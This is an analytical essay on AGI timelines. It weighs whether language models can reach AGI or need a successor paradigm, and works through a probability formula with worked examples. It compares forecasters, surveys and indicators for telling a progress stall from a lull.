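The magazine Transformer traces many of them to one complaint, that language models can't learn from a modest amount of experience. A teenager in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence. Language models have memorised every book about driving and still can't drive. The AI model that steers Waymo's robotaxis can, but it has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, and it still sometimes drives in circles.

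LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to fix this with his abstract predictive network, a kind of world model. A second system would act, learn from the consequences and apply those lessons in new situations. It could try out actions inside the world model first, which should reduce the number of real attempts it needs. An early version has worked on a small scale, with a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moving specific objects on command without having seen them before. But such simulated planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks, while running a business or a research project involves goals nested inside other goals over months.

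Silver makes a similar diagnosis but has more faith in trial and error, and plans for AI to learn purely from experience. Ilya Sutskever's bet is less specific. He describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and says it's now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

The leading companies are also looking for successors without waiting for progress to stall. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build large generative models that simulate the world. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he bets there is another architecture to find, as big an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, the networks before it. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The remark is at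 least a change of emphasis, but it is weaker evidence of a dead end than Marcus suggests, because one can expect a much better architecture and still think the present one would eventually reach AGI.

All this supports Alexander's claim that there are other approaches to try, but it goes against his claim that nobody will pursue them until scaling fails. His estimate of a "few months" is harder to believe. None of these programmes has produced anything close to a language model's range of abilities, and their founders disagree about what is missing, so several are probably wrong. A replacement also has to beat the language models of 2030. X-ray lithography kept running into the same problem of competing with a technology that was still improving.

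### How many insights are missing

A single missing idea could turn up at any time. If several are missing, the wait is longer, especially if researchers have to find them one after another. In a toy model, each insight has a constant chance of being found per unit of time and takes ten years to find on average. The median wait is about 7 years for one insight and about 16 years for three that different teams can pursue in parallel. If each of the three must be found before work on the next can start, the median wait is about 27 years.

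Nobody knows how many breakthroughs are missing, and experts have been both too optimistic and too vague about this before. In the 1990s, Levinson argued in *Speech recognition technology* that the field needed "a revolution in our thinking" and more basic research, while colleagues he disagreed with expected incremental improvements to bring machines to human accuracy. Deep networks provided something like that revolution well over a decade later. Levinson was right that it was needed, but this didn't help anyone predict when it would come.

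New ideas may also be getting harder to find. Economists estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every thirteen years, so the number of researchers has to double in that time to keep the rate of discovery constant. AI research has so far grown much faster than that. The number of machine learning papers has doubled every two years, growing more than twentyfold since the transformer appeared. Alexander thinks growth in the workforce usually offsets the growing difficulty, and should more than offset it in AI.

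Yet nothing has replaced the transformer. Either a successor is getting harder to find much faster than the economy-wide figure suggests, or most of the additional researchers have been working on other problems.

### Seven million papers

Lu, Bao and colleagues argue for the second explanation in their October 2026 preprint, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They think each breakthrough attracts so many researchers to one approach that it uses up the variety of ideas the next breakthrough would have come from.

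The study measured attention by taking the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract and calculating how unevenly each year's papers were spread over those keywords. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets the same attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed at about 0.26 for decades, including the years after deep learning's breakthrough in 2012. It began to climb in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent in the same period.

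The team also followed 3.7 million researchers and recorded 918,862 moves between the subfields of AI, systems and theory. Just under 54 percent of the moves ended in AI. This indicates a fairly modest pull toward AI, since there were only three possible destinations and AI already produces about half of all papers.

The claim about exhaustion is based on counting nouns. Lu and colleagues treat a noun as an established idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years below that level. They fitted an S-curve to the number of living ideas after each breakthrough, and they compare the curve's ceiling to the number of animals a habitat can support. Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the count later fell below it, slightly in the cycle after the 2012 breakthrough and severely in the one after the transformer. They found a similar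 pattern after two breakthroughs in structural biology. The count for large language models already seems to be bending down, although they concede that the period since 2022 is "too thin for a definitive claim".

Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) raises the obvious objection that counting nouns isn't the same as counting ideas. Researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. Computing power, investment and commercial demand grew along with transformer research, so the study can't isolate the transformer as the cause. It also misses unpublished work inside companies, where a successor might well be in development. Its definition of an established idea relies on data from the following year, so these ideas are hardest to count in the most recent years, when the decline is supposed to be starting.

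Lu and colleagues also found that peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. If the decline is real, unusual papers may be getting a less expert reading. But of the conferences listed in the study, only ICLR covers the whole period, and most of the others appear only in 2023 or 2024, so a changing mix of conferences could account for part of the drop.

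Even if attention has narrowed as much as the study suggests, the wait for a successor may not have grown. The Gini coefficient measures how attention is divided, not how much there is. If a field grows twentyfold and the share of people working outside the mainstream falls by half, ten times as many people work outside it as before. The concern is more convincing for the things a new approach needs besides researchers, such as large amounts of compute and reviewers who understand the work. This study alone doesn't justify adding years to a forecast, but it is a fair reason to doubt that twenty times as many papers means anything like twenty times the search effort.

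### AI systems in the search

AI might shorten the search by doing some of it. Altman suggested using AI to help find the new architecture, and the introduction published with Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI now puts a higher priority on having AI do AI research than on making models that sell.

Figures from inside Anthropic are encouraging. Employees reported a fourfold speedup in coding, and METR credited AI with most of the near-doubling in the company's pace of progress.

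But research as a whole speeds up less than coding does. If coding is half the work of finding a new method and the rest goes at the old speed, a nine-year search shrinks to between five and six years. If coding is only a quarter of the work, the search takes more than seven years.

Naam agrees that AI is already helping to improve itself but doubts that the effect will snowball. He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain would lead to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, and the later gains together would add 11 to 25 percent to progress. This is hard to reconcile with the near-doubling at Anthropic, but the two estimates use different data and measures. Naam also stresses that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if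 AI falls well short of his threshold for progress that sustains itself indefinitely, it could still shorten the search for a successor by years.

It is less clear whether AI helps with the search for a successor. Current systems are well suited to coding and testing a proposed architecture, but much less suited to choosing which strange ideas are worth pursuing. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2026 Nature study that found that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow the focus of science. If AI assistants mostly help people do more of what is already popular, they will speed up work on language models far more than work on a replacement.

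A stall would limit this help but not eliminate it. The AI systems available to look for a successor would be roughly as capable as the best the paradigm had produced, but companies could run a great many of them. A language model could be too clumsy or unreliable to count as AGI and still be good enough to help invent something better.

### From a new idea to a working system

The wait continues after someone finds the idea. Five years passed between the transformer's invention in 2017 and ChatGPT. Alexander argues that most of that time went into scaling up, which won't have to happen again because the data centres now exist. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough compute to train a model as large as the human brain.

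The earlier cases partly support him. Deep networks beat the old speech recognisers almost as soon as researchers trained them on the same data, and Girshick and colleagues published their detector about a year after a deep network won the main image-labelling contest. But a good idea can also fail at first because people don't yet know how to use it. At about the same time, another team tried a deep network on object detection and scored 30.5 percent on the 2007 version of PASCAL VOC, against 58.5 for Girshick and colleagues. Speech recognition got its new method in 2011, but the Switchboard error rate took four more years to fall to 8 percent, which was still twice the human rate.

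The more a successor resembles what companies already have, the faster they could scale it up. A new type of neural network that trains on text and runs well on today's chips might need only a year or two. One that computes very differently might need new chips first. A system that learns from physical experience would also need a way to gather that experience, because there is no equivalent of the web to download it from. Waymo can simulate billions of miles, but it can collect real miles only as fast as its cars drive them.

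Companies would also need the money and the willingness to try a new method. Existing data centres would remain after a stall, but their chips would be busy serving paying customers, and investors disappointed by one method might be slow to fund another. According to Fortner, speech recognition lost its funding after accuracy levelled off, several years before deep networks arrived.

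## Turning the judgement into a timeline

A forecaster who has views on how far language models can go, and on how long a replacement would take, still has to turn them into dates. Most people who take the runway argument seriously are, at least implicitly, averaging over two possibilities. Either present methods are enough to reach AGI, and the question is how soon, or somebody has to find a successor and scale it up first:

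$$P(\text{AGI by } Y) = q \times P_{\text{present}}(Y) + (1-q) \times P_{\text{successor}}(Y)$$

Here q is the probability that present methods suffice for AGI. P_present(Y) is the chance that they reach AGI by year Y if they suffice. P_successor(Y) is the chance that somebody has found and scaled up a successor by year Y if present methods don't suffice.

### An example for 2030

Suppose it is the end of 2026 and the forecaster wants the chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The inputs here are illustrative, not estimates. If present methods suffice, they have a 70 percent chance of producing AGI in those four years. If they don't, AGI requires a successor to the nine-year-old transformer, and companies then need two years to scale the new method up. The successor therefore has to appear within two years, which under Lindy's law has a probability of 2/(9+2), or 18 percent.

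| | Sceptic (q = 0.3) | Believer (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods get there | 0.3 × 70% = 21% | 0.7 × 70% = 49% |
| A successor gets there | 0.7 × 18% = 13% | 0.3 × 18% = 5% |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | 34% | 54% |

The sceptic thinks language models will probably never reach AGI, but still ends up with a one in three chance of AGI by 2030. That probability is 18 percent even at q = 0, and rises to 70 percent at q = 1. Changing q by ten points moves it by only about five points, so people can disagree strongly about the method without being very far apart on the date.

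The sceptic's total depends more than the believer's on the length of the wait, the input with the least evidence behind it. A power law with k = 0.5 gives the successor a 10 percent chance instead of 18, and one with k = 2 gives it 33 percent. Across that range, the sceptic's total runs from 28 to 44 percent and the believer's from 52 to 59. If scaling up takes four years instead of two, nothing found after 2026 can be ready in time, and the totals drop to 21 percent for the sceptic and 49 percent for the believer.

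### Why the yearly chance falls

To extend the example past 2030, give present methods the same chance in each of the first four years, which works out at 26 percent a year if they suffice. Then let the inputs slow down. In the middle case for inputs, effective compute grows about a third as fast once the runway ends. Applying that slowdown from the start of 2031 cuts the 26 percent to a little under 10. The overall chance for each year, assuming that AGI hasn't arrived before the year begins, is then:

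| Year | Sceptic (q = 0.3) | Believer (q = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 18% |
| 2028 | 6% | 16% |
| 2029 | 13% | 19% |
| 2030 | 12% | 18% |
| 2031 | 8% | 9% |
| 2034 | 7% | 8% |

(The rise in 2029 comes from the two-year scaling time, since no successor can be ready before then.)

The believer's yearly chance halves in 2031, mostly because the inputs have slowed. If the inputs had kept growing at the old pace, the chance would be 16 percent. The rest of the fall comes from four years of rapid growth without AGI, which are evidence that present methods don't suffice. By the end of 2030, that evidence should have lowered the believer's q from 70 percent to 46 percent and the sceptic's from 30 percent to 14 percent.

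In 2027 the believer's yearly chance is more than twice the sceptic's, but by 2031 the two are nearly equal. Their median dates are still four years apart, at mid-2030 for the believer and mid-2034 for the sceptic.

### What the formula leaves out

The same investors fund the work behind both terms, so the forecaster has to estimate the successor's chances in a world where an enormous investment has just failed. Lindy's law doesn't account for that. Language models could also fall short of AGI and still be very profitable, in which case the search for a successor would have plenty of money, chips and AI assistance.

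Some shocks would lower both terms. 80,000 Hours mentions an economic crisis, a regulatory crackdown and a conflict over Taiwan, and notes that in February 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25 percent. A 25 percent chance of a shock that halves both terms would lower the totals for 2030 from 34 and 54 percent to 30 and 48 percent.

If the transformer falls short, its successor may too. Giving that successor only a 50 percent chance of being enough halves its contribution and lowers the totals to 27 and 52 percent. This matters more in the longer run, because the forecaster then has to add the wait for a second successor.

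The answer also depends on how q is defined. Someone who thinks language models would reach AGI with a trillion times today's compute could set q = 1 because they suffice in principle, which gives almost no chance by 2030, or q = 0 because they don't suffice in practice, which gives 18 percent. The same belief gives different answers because the formula lets a successor arrive only when present methods aren't enough. It is better to count present methods as sufficient only if they would work at a scale somebody could afford. Letting a successor arrive first even when present methods are sufficient raises the totals slightly, to 35 and 58 percent if the two routes are independent.

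### Forecasters who argue about speed

Benjamin Todd's forecast for 80,000 Hours, as of October 2026, has three scenarios. He gives very roughly a 40 percent chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, and 30 percent to a medium one, in which progress begins to slow but AI still crosses the threshold before 2036. The other 30 percent covers everything else, including a long scenario in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but never manages the rest. The figures assume no major pause, and he warns that they can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

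If "fast" means by the end of 2029, his numbers imply about a 16 percent chance per year until then and about 11 percent per year from 2030 to 2035. This drop is much smaller than the believer's in the table, and smaller than his remark that the yearly probability drops substantially would suggest. This may be partly because he expects progress to slow gradually and thinks an AI close to the threshold in 2029 could still cross it in the early 2030s.

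Todd estimates the first term by extrapolating from the earnings of frontier AI companies. They earn around $100 billion a year, and if that tripled annually, it would reach about $10 trillion around 2030. He guesses that systems earning that much would be close to AGI, since $10 trillion is just under a tenth of world output and white-collar wages are about a quarter. He calls this an order-of-magnitude guess.

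He also extends METR's trend at 80 percent reliability, from three-hour tasks today to month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. If the task length doubles every four months and a month has about 167 working hours, it reaches a month in the summer of 2028 and a year in late 2029. In the middle case for inputs, fast growth ends in 2029. On these figures, AI would reach year-long programming tasks just as growth in inputs slows, so an error of a year in either estimate could decide whether it reaches them before the slowdown.

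Todd doesn't give a q, and his view of drivers partly removes the need for one. New drivers have appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances every ten years or so. He expects both to continue while compute and research talent keep growing. He has doubts about ill-defined work that takes months, where answers can't be checked quickly during training. If AI never learns such work, companies will eventually have automated all the checkable tasks, revenue will stop growing, and open-source models will catch up and reduce profits. Investment would then dry up because the method had fallen short, and the runway would end even if chips and power were still plentiful.

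The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed models of AI progress, is more optimistic about the first term. According to 80,000 Hours, compute growth slows gradually in the group's model, in line with Epoch AI's argument about construction delays. The group still expects an automated coder around 2027–2030, because AI would make up for the slowdown by speeding up research. Its forecasters estimate that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, and that on the current trend the gain would reach 20-fold in 2028, enough to visibly speed up AI progress.

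If coding is half of research, though, a 20-fold gain in coding makes research only 1.9 times as fast. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress after 2029 would raise the growth of effective compute from about a third of its old rate to about half. So the forecast holds only if AI helps with more than coding, or if the automated coder arrives before the inputs slow down much.

Nesov and Ord are more pessimistic about the same term. Nesov projects that after 2028, the next 2,000-fold increase in compute would take until about 2045. This mainly concerns how slowly present methods would advance if they hadn't succeeded by 2028, but it also bears on the second term, since researchers need compute to try out new methods.

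Ord expected some slowdown in 2026, though not necessarily much, and "appreciable slowing" from 2027. He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Scaling would then matter maybe half as much as before. He added that METR's horizons might keep rising anyway, because companies can spend more on each attempt and the measure barely accounts for the cost. Someone could accept all this and still think present methods will reach AGI, a few years later than Todd expects.

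### Forecasters who doubt the method

Thane Ruthenis, who posts on LessWrong, disputes q itself. In *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), he expects that no known way of improving AI is enough to reach AGI. He thinks a language model can solve a scattered set of problems whose solutions were in its training data, plus their close neighbours. In his view, a model that can do one task often can't do a very similar one, though a person usually could. He also expected RL to turn models into tools that are reliable for particular tasks but fail outside them.

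Yet his timeline isn't especially long. He doesn't think many insights are missing and guesses that finding them will take 5 to 15 years, which from March 2025 means 2030 to 2040. He allows less than a year between the discovery and a system that, by default, kills everyone. Spreading the probability evenly over his range puts the median in early 2035, less than a year after the sceptic's median in the example. His pessimism about language models is offset by his expectation that something will replace them unusually soon.

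LeCun holds the same two views. He thinks the industry's focus on language models leads to a dead end, but 80,000 Hours quotes him in a 2025 interview as saying that AGI is "several years" away, not centuries and perhaps not even decades. A forecaster who cites either man to support long timelines uses his view of the first term and omits his view of the second.

### Panels and surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers the April and May round. The median forecast was an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

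Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Half of 80 percent is 40, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40 percent than 50. Multiplying medians from different questions is only a rough guide, but the result is still surprisingly low. A forecaster who set q to zero and used Lindy's law with two years of scaling would reach an even chance by the end of 2037 and 71 percent by the end of 2050. To get down to 40 percent, the forecaster would have to think that the next paradigm is only slightly more likely than not to be enough, or that the wait will be much longer than Lindy's law implies. The panel's demanding definition of AGI probably explains part of the gap.

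The survey question closest to q is from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. People often cite this result as evidence for long timelines, but the statement gives no date and doesn't cover successors to current approaches. The remaining 24 percent is the share of respondents who chose neither answer, not a probability that anyone gave, so it can't be used as a value for q.

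The meaning of the answers also depends on what respondents counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were about six months old at the time. Someone who expected AGI to need another driver of that kind could reasonably have answered "unlikely", even though adding a driver wouldn't make a new paradigm.

The most recent expert statement is the third five-yearly report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions. One is that scaling drove the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute. The panel thinks this is shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference scaling.

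The panel's conclusion is narrower than the headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, which sounds like a verdict on the whole paradigm. According to Constantin, the panel expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms and longer reasoning, with models getting smaller. Language models already improve in these ways, so a reader could accept the finding and keep a high q. None of the 12 conclusions gives a date for AGI, and the last is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues.

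The report's economic findings more directly challenge optimists about the first term. According to Constantin, the panel found that AI's effect doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue has grown extraordinarily fast, but it comes from other companies' spending. If those customers don't eventually see returns, they will stop increasing their spending, and the $10 trillion extrapolation will fail long before 2030.

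### What each of them means by AGI

Some of the distance between these forecasts comes from their targets.

| Forecast | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, AGI | A system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people | more than 50% by 2035 |
| 80,000 Hours, fast scenario | AI that can have transformative effects | 40%, within a few years |
| AI Futures Project, first milestone | An automated coder | around 2027–2030 |
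| AI Futures Project, second milestone | AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks | 1–3 years after the first |
| *A Bear Case* | AGI or, for readers who already call today's models that, "autonomous", "transformative" or "innovative" AI | roughly 2030–2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050 (experts), if before 2100 |

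The difference between "almost all" and "every" is large in practice. An AI that outperformed strong professionals in 95 percent of desk jobs would probably meet Todd's definition, but it wouldn't meet the institute's until it had mastered the rest. Those jobs would likely involve a lot of ill-defined, long-running work, where progress is slowest. The institute's question also requires most panellists to agree, which could take a while even after the system exists.

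An automated coder is a much lower bar than either. Todd thinks an AI able to do year-long programming tasks could probably handle only days or weeks of messier work, and he wouldn't quite call that AGI. But the lower bar may be the relevant one for the runway argument, where the threshold is AI that can keep its own progress going. A person could agree with the AI Futures Project about the coder and with the institute's experts about AGI if they thought automating code would speed up research only a little.

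### Forecasts that have come due

No forecast of AGI itself can be checked yet, but several smaller predictions can. Todd reports one of his own in 80,000 Hours. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. He doesn't specify which of the benchmark's tiers he meant, but by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of even the hardest tier. Todd already expected fast progress, and the score he predicted for 2030 still came about four years early.

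Ruthenis did better on this one. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, about nine months too early, though he allowed that it might take years. He didn't expect longer reasoning to lead to "math being solved", and he wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might not stand. According to 80,000 Hours, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of which had been open for decades. OpenAI says that results nobody has formally verified could still contain errors. Mathematics also isn't completely solved. In September, Epoch AI counted six AI solutions on its list of 50 unsolved research problems. Still, the October results are close enough to his exception that a reader in late 2026 should check whether he still holds his forecast before relying on it.

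His prediction about GPT-5 is harder to score. He expected it to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. On the ECI, each model scored about 12 points higher than the one before. But he was imagining that each model would use far more pretraining compute than the last, and OpenAI gave the name GPT-5 to a model that probably used less than GPT-4.5. He had also said in advance that benchmark jumps would be meaningless, so a high score couldn't have counted against him. The evidence on agents is clearer. He thought they broke down once a software project became complex, and expected other views to lose most of their credibility by the end of 2025. By early 2026, many software engineers found coding agents extremely useful.

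Other people reversed themselves within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Early in 2026, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours set out to explain why people were growing bearish about AI and expecting AGI later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he says the result "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published", but still lists four reasons why timelines could be long.

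The slight slowdown Ord forecast for 2026 hasn't appeared on the ECI, where the record kept rising at about 14 points a year through September. He had hedged that forecast heavily, and his main prediction starts in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because the experts could be underestimating benchmark progress and still be about right on how long AI will take to master every desk job.

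Most of these misses were in the same direction, and most involved mathematics or programming, where software can check the answers. They are good evidence that forecasters have set the first term too low for checkable work. They are much weaker evidence about q, since people who make the main case against present methods already accept that AI will become superhuman at such tasks. The enthusiasts' dates will soon be tested too. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he was more confident than ever that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away, which means between January 2027 and January 2028. That phrase is vague enough that people will probably disagree about whether he was right.

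## Telling a stall from a lull

A lull and a stall look the same at first. In a lull, progress recovers without a new paradigm, because a bigger data centre opens, a company fixes a training problem or another driver of progress takes over. In a stall, progress stays slow until a new paradigm arrives. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs signs that are much more common in one than in the other. Disappointing flagship models don't qualify, because they are common in both.

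### Steve Newman's list

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, the blogger Steve Newman (2025) described a slow and a fast path to AGI and gave one of the more specific lists of signs of the fast path that the public could check. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

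| Sign of a fast path | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving, including on problems without clear answers | Yes for mathematics and programming, open for the rest |
| A larger model is much better on many fronts, preferably by the end of 2025 | Yes, a few months late, with Claude Mythos Preview |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Yes |
| People widely use agents for long, open-ended tasks | Yes in programming, unclear elsewhere |
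| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists attempts to trick it | Open |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters because it adapts to the job | Open |
| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models arrives every year | No clear case since 2024 |

Newman thought the most important question was how much AI speeds up AI research, but he doubted that outsiders could see it. METR's study of Anthropic now gives them a partial view. In Newman's slow scenario, which runs to 2035, AI accelerates the people looking for breakthroughs "by only a factor of two". METR estimates that Anthropic's models are already improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, since models can improve quickly without conceptual breakthroughs, but the comparison suggests his slow scenario was too slow on this point.

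Newman's list is less useful for telling a stall from a lull. Adoption can lag because of regulation or inertia, and he says this wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress toward AGI. The signs about larger models, spending, breakthroughs and work without clear answers are more useful here. The list below keeps those and adds three that relate more directly to returns.

| Indicator | In a stall | In a lull | How early it shows | What can fake it |
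|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger pretraining run | Falls short of the trend at several companies | Beats the trend once the run works | At release, and months earlier inside the company | A botched run, or better RL |
| Gain per tenfold compute | Shrinks while methods stay the same | Holds steady while compute grows slowly | Early, but mostly inside companies | New data or a new way of splitting text |
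| Several measures over two generations of models | All slow down, at every leading company | One measure or one company slows down | After a year or more | Saturated or overlapping tests, unreleased models |
| Cost of reaching a fixed score | Falls little faster than chip prices | Keeps falling quickly | Within months | Subsidised prices |
| Work that is hard to check | Stays flat even as companies train for it | Catches up after a delay | Late | Changing tastes among graders |
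| A new driver | None within about two years of the old one fading | One takes over within that time | Often only in hindsight | A new name for an old driver |
| Spending and staff | Companies cut training and move people to other architectures | Companies keep buying compute | Spending every quarter, staff moves late | Interest rates or a market crash |

### Pretraining as a test case

Pretraining has already been through a slowdown that many people thought was permanent. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives outsiders their best view of it so far. In November 2026 the company published the log-perplexity of its base models, the kind of prediction loss that scaling laws describe. It tested the models on a portion of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these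 are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. At the slower rate, the total fall since 2022 comes to between 0.07 and 0.09, roughly the size of the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This suggests that OpenAI's base models improved very little in the three years after GPT-4. People who said at the time that pretraining had slowed were right, but the slowdown was temporary. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, draws the same conclusion from the chart.

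The cause of the jump matters for predicting what comes next. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of it. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model internally named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply the accumulated improvements to chips it already had. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work.

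If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the recent pace shouldn't last. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.043 a year. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. If the 0.76 model dates from about September 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in early 2027 at the pace since February, or in the first half of 2028 at the average pace since GPT-4. Even that slower pace wouldn't be a stall, since it is about twice the rate before 2026.

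Loss is an imperfect indicator. It is an average per token, so a company can change the score by splitting text into tokens differently, without improving the model. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. Pachocki expects loss to fall more slowly as it nears that floor, but thinks the smaller improvements there will bring larger gains in intelligence. If he is right, the loss curve could flatten even though progress has not stalled.

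Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with his company's own curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out everything a model learns through RL, so base models could improve while the finished products stagnated, or the reverse.

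OpenAI's chart also plots loss against dates rather than compute, so it can't show whether the gain from each tenfold increase in compute has shrunk. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, better algorithms could be masking a decline in the gains from additional compute. The last public comparison is still between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

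### One company at a time

The record on a benchmark index combines several companies' histories, so a change at one company can look like a change in the whole field. A comment from November 2026 on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) makes this point about the ECI. The record sped up in 2024 because OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, so the field hasn't sped up fourfold.

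nostalgebraist asks why the later change shouldn't be the same one, large-scale RL for reasoning, arriving at Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. On that reading, part of Anthropic's speed is a one-time gain, and growth could ease once it is complete without anything having gone wrong with the method. METR's account leaves some room for this. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. The estimated speedup also falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

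Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), sets aside METR's trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that one substantial jump at Mythos fits the data well if growth is also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. Such a jump makes a trend drawn through two points far steeper, so the next model looks disappointing by comparison. This is one reason to wait for two generations of models. Measurement error is another, since the interval for Gemini 3 Pro's ECI score in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* runs from 151.5 to 158.4, a width equal to half a year of progress at the current rate.

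Looking at companies separately also gives a better test for a stall. The leading companies all train large language models, so if that method is reaching its limits, they should slow down at roughly similar levels of capability, whatever their internal problems. If one slows down while another passes it, the likelier explanation is a failed training run or a badly chosen strategy.

### Cost, judgement and money

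A comment under Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* proposes comparing the doubling times of inference costs and the time horizon. If both double every four months, the cost of AI per hour of human work it replaces stays the same. If costs double every three months, they rise 16-fold in a year while the horizon rises eightfold, so each hour becomes twice as expensive. Companies can't pay for this indefinitely.

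If the cost of reaching a fixed score is falling, that suggests a slowdown is a lull but doesn't prove it. The cost fell quickly during the slow months after GPT-4, which turned out to be a lull. However, engineers can also keep making a design cheaper after its performance has stopped improving. A cost that stopped falling would therefore be stronger evidence of a stall than a falling cost is of a lull.

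The most worrying evidence is on work that is hard to check. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since shortened the proof from 17.4 million to 76,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. But Kahn also notes that many models remain poor at basic office tasks, and Mowshowitz thinks AI is still remarkably bad at writing.

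Naam's evidence of a gap between benchmarks and real work covers Google as well as OpenAI, and he thinks the gap is getting wider. This fits Newman's slow scenario, in which AI masters self-contained problems while people still have to do the messy parts of the job.

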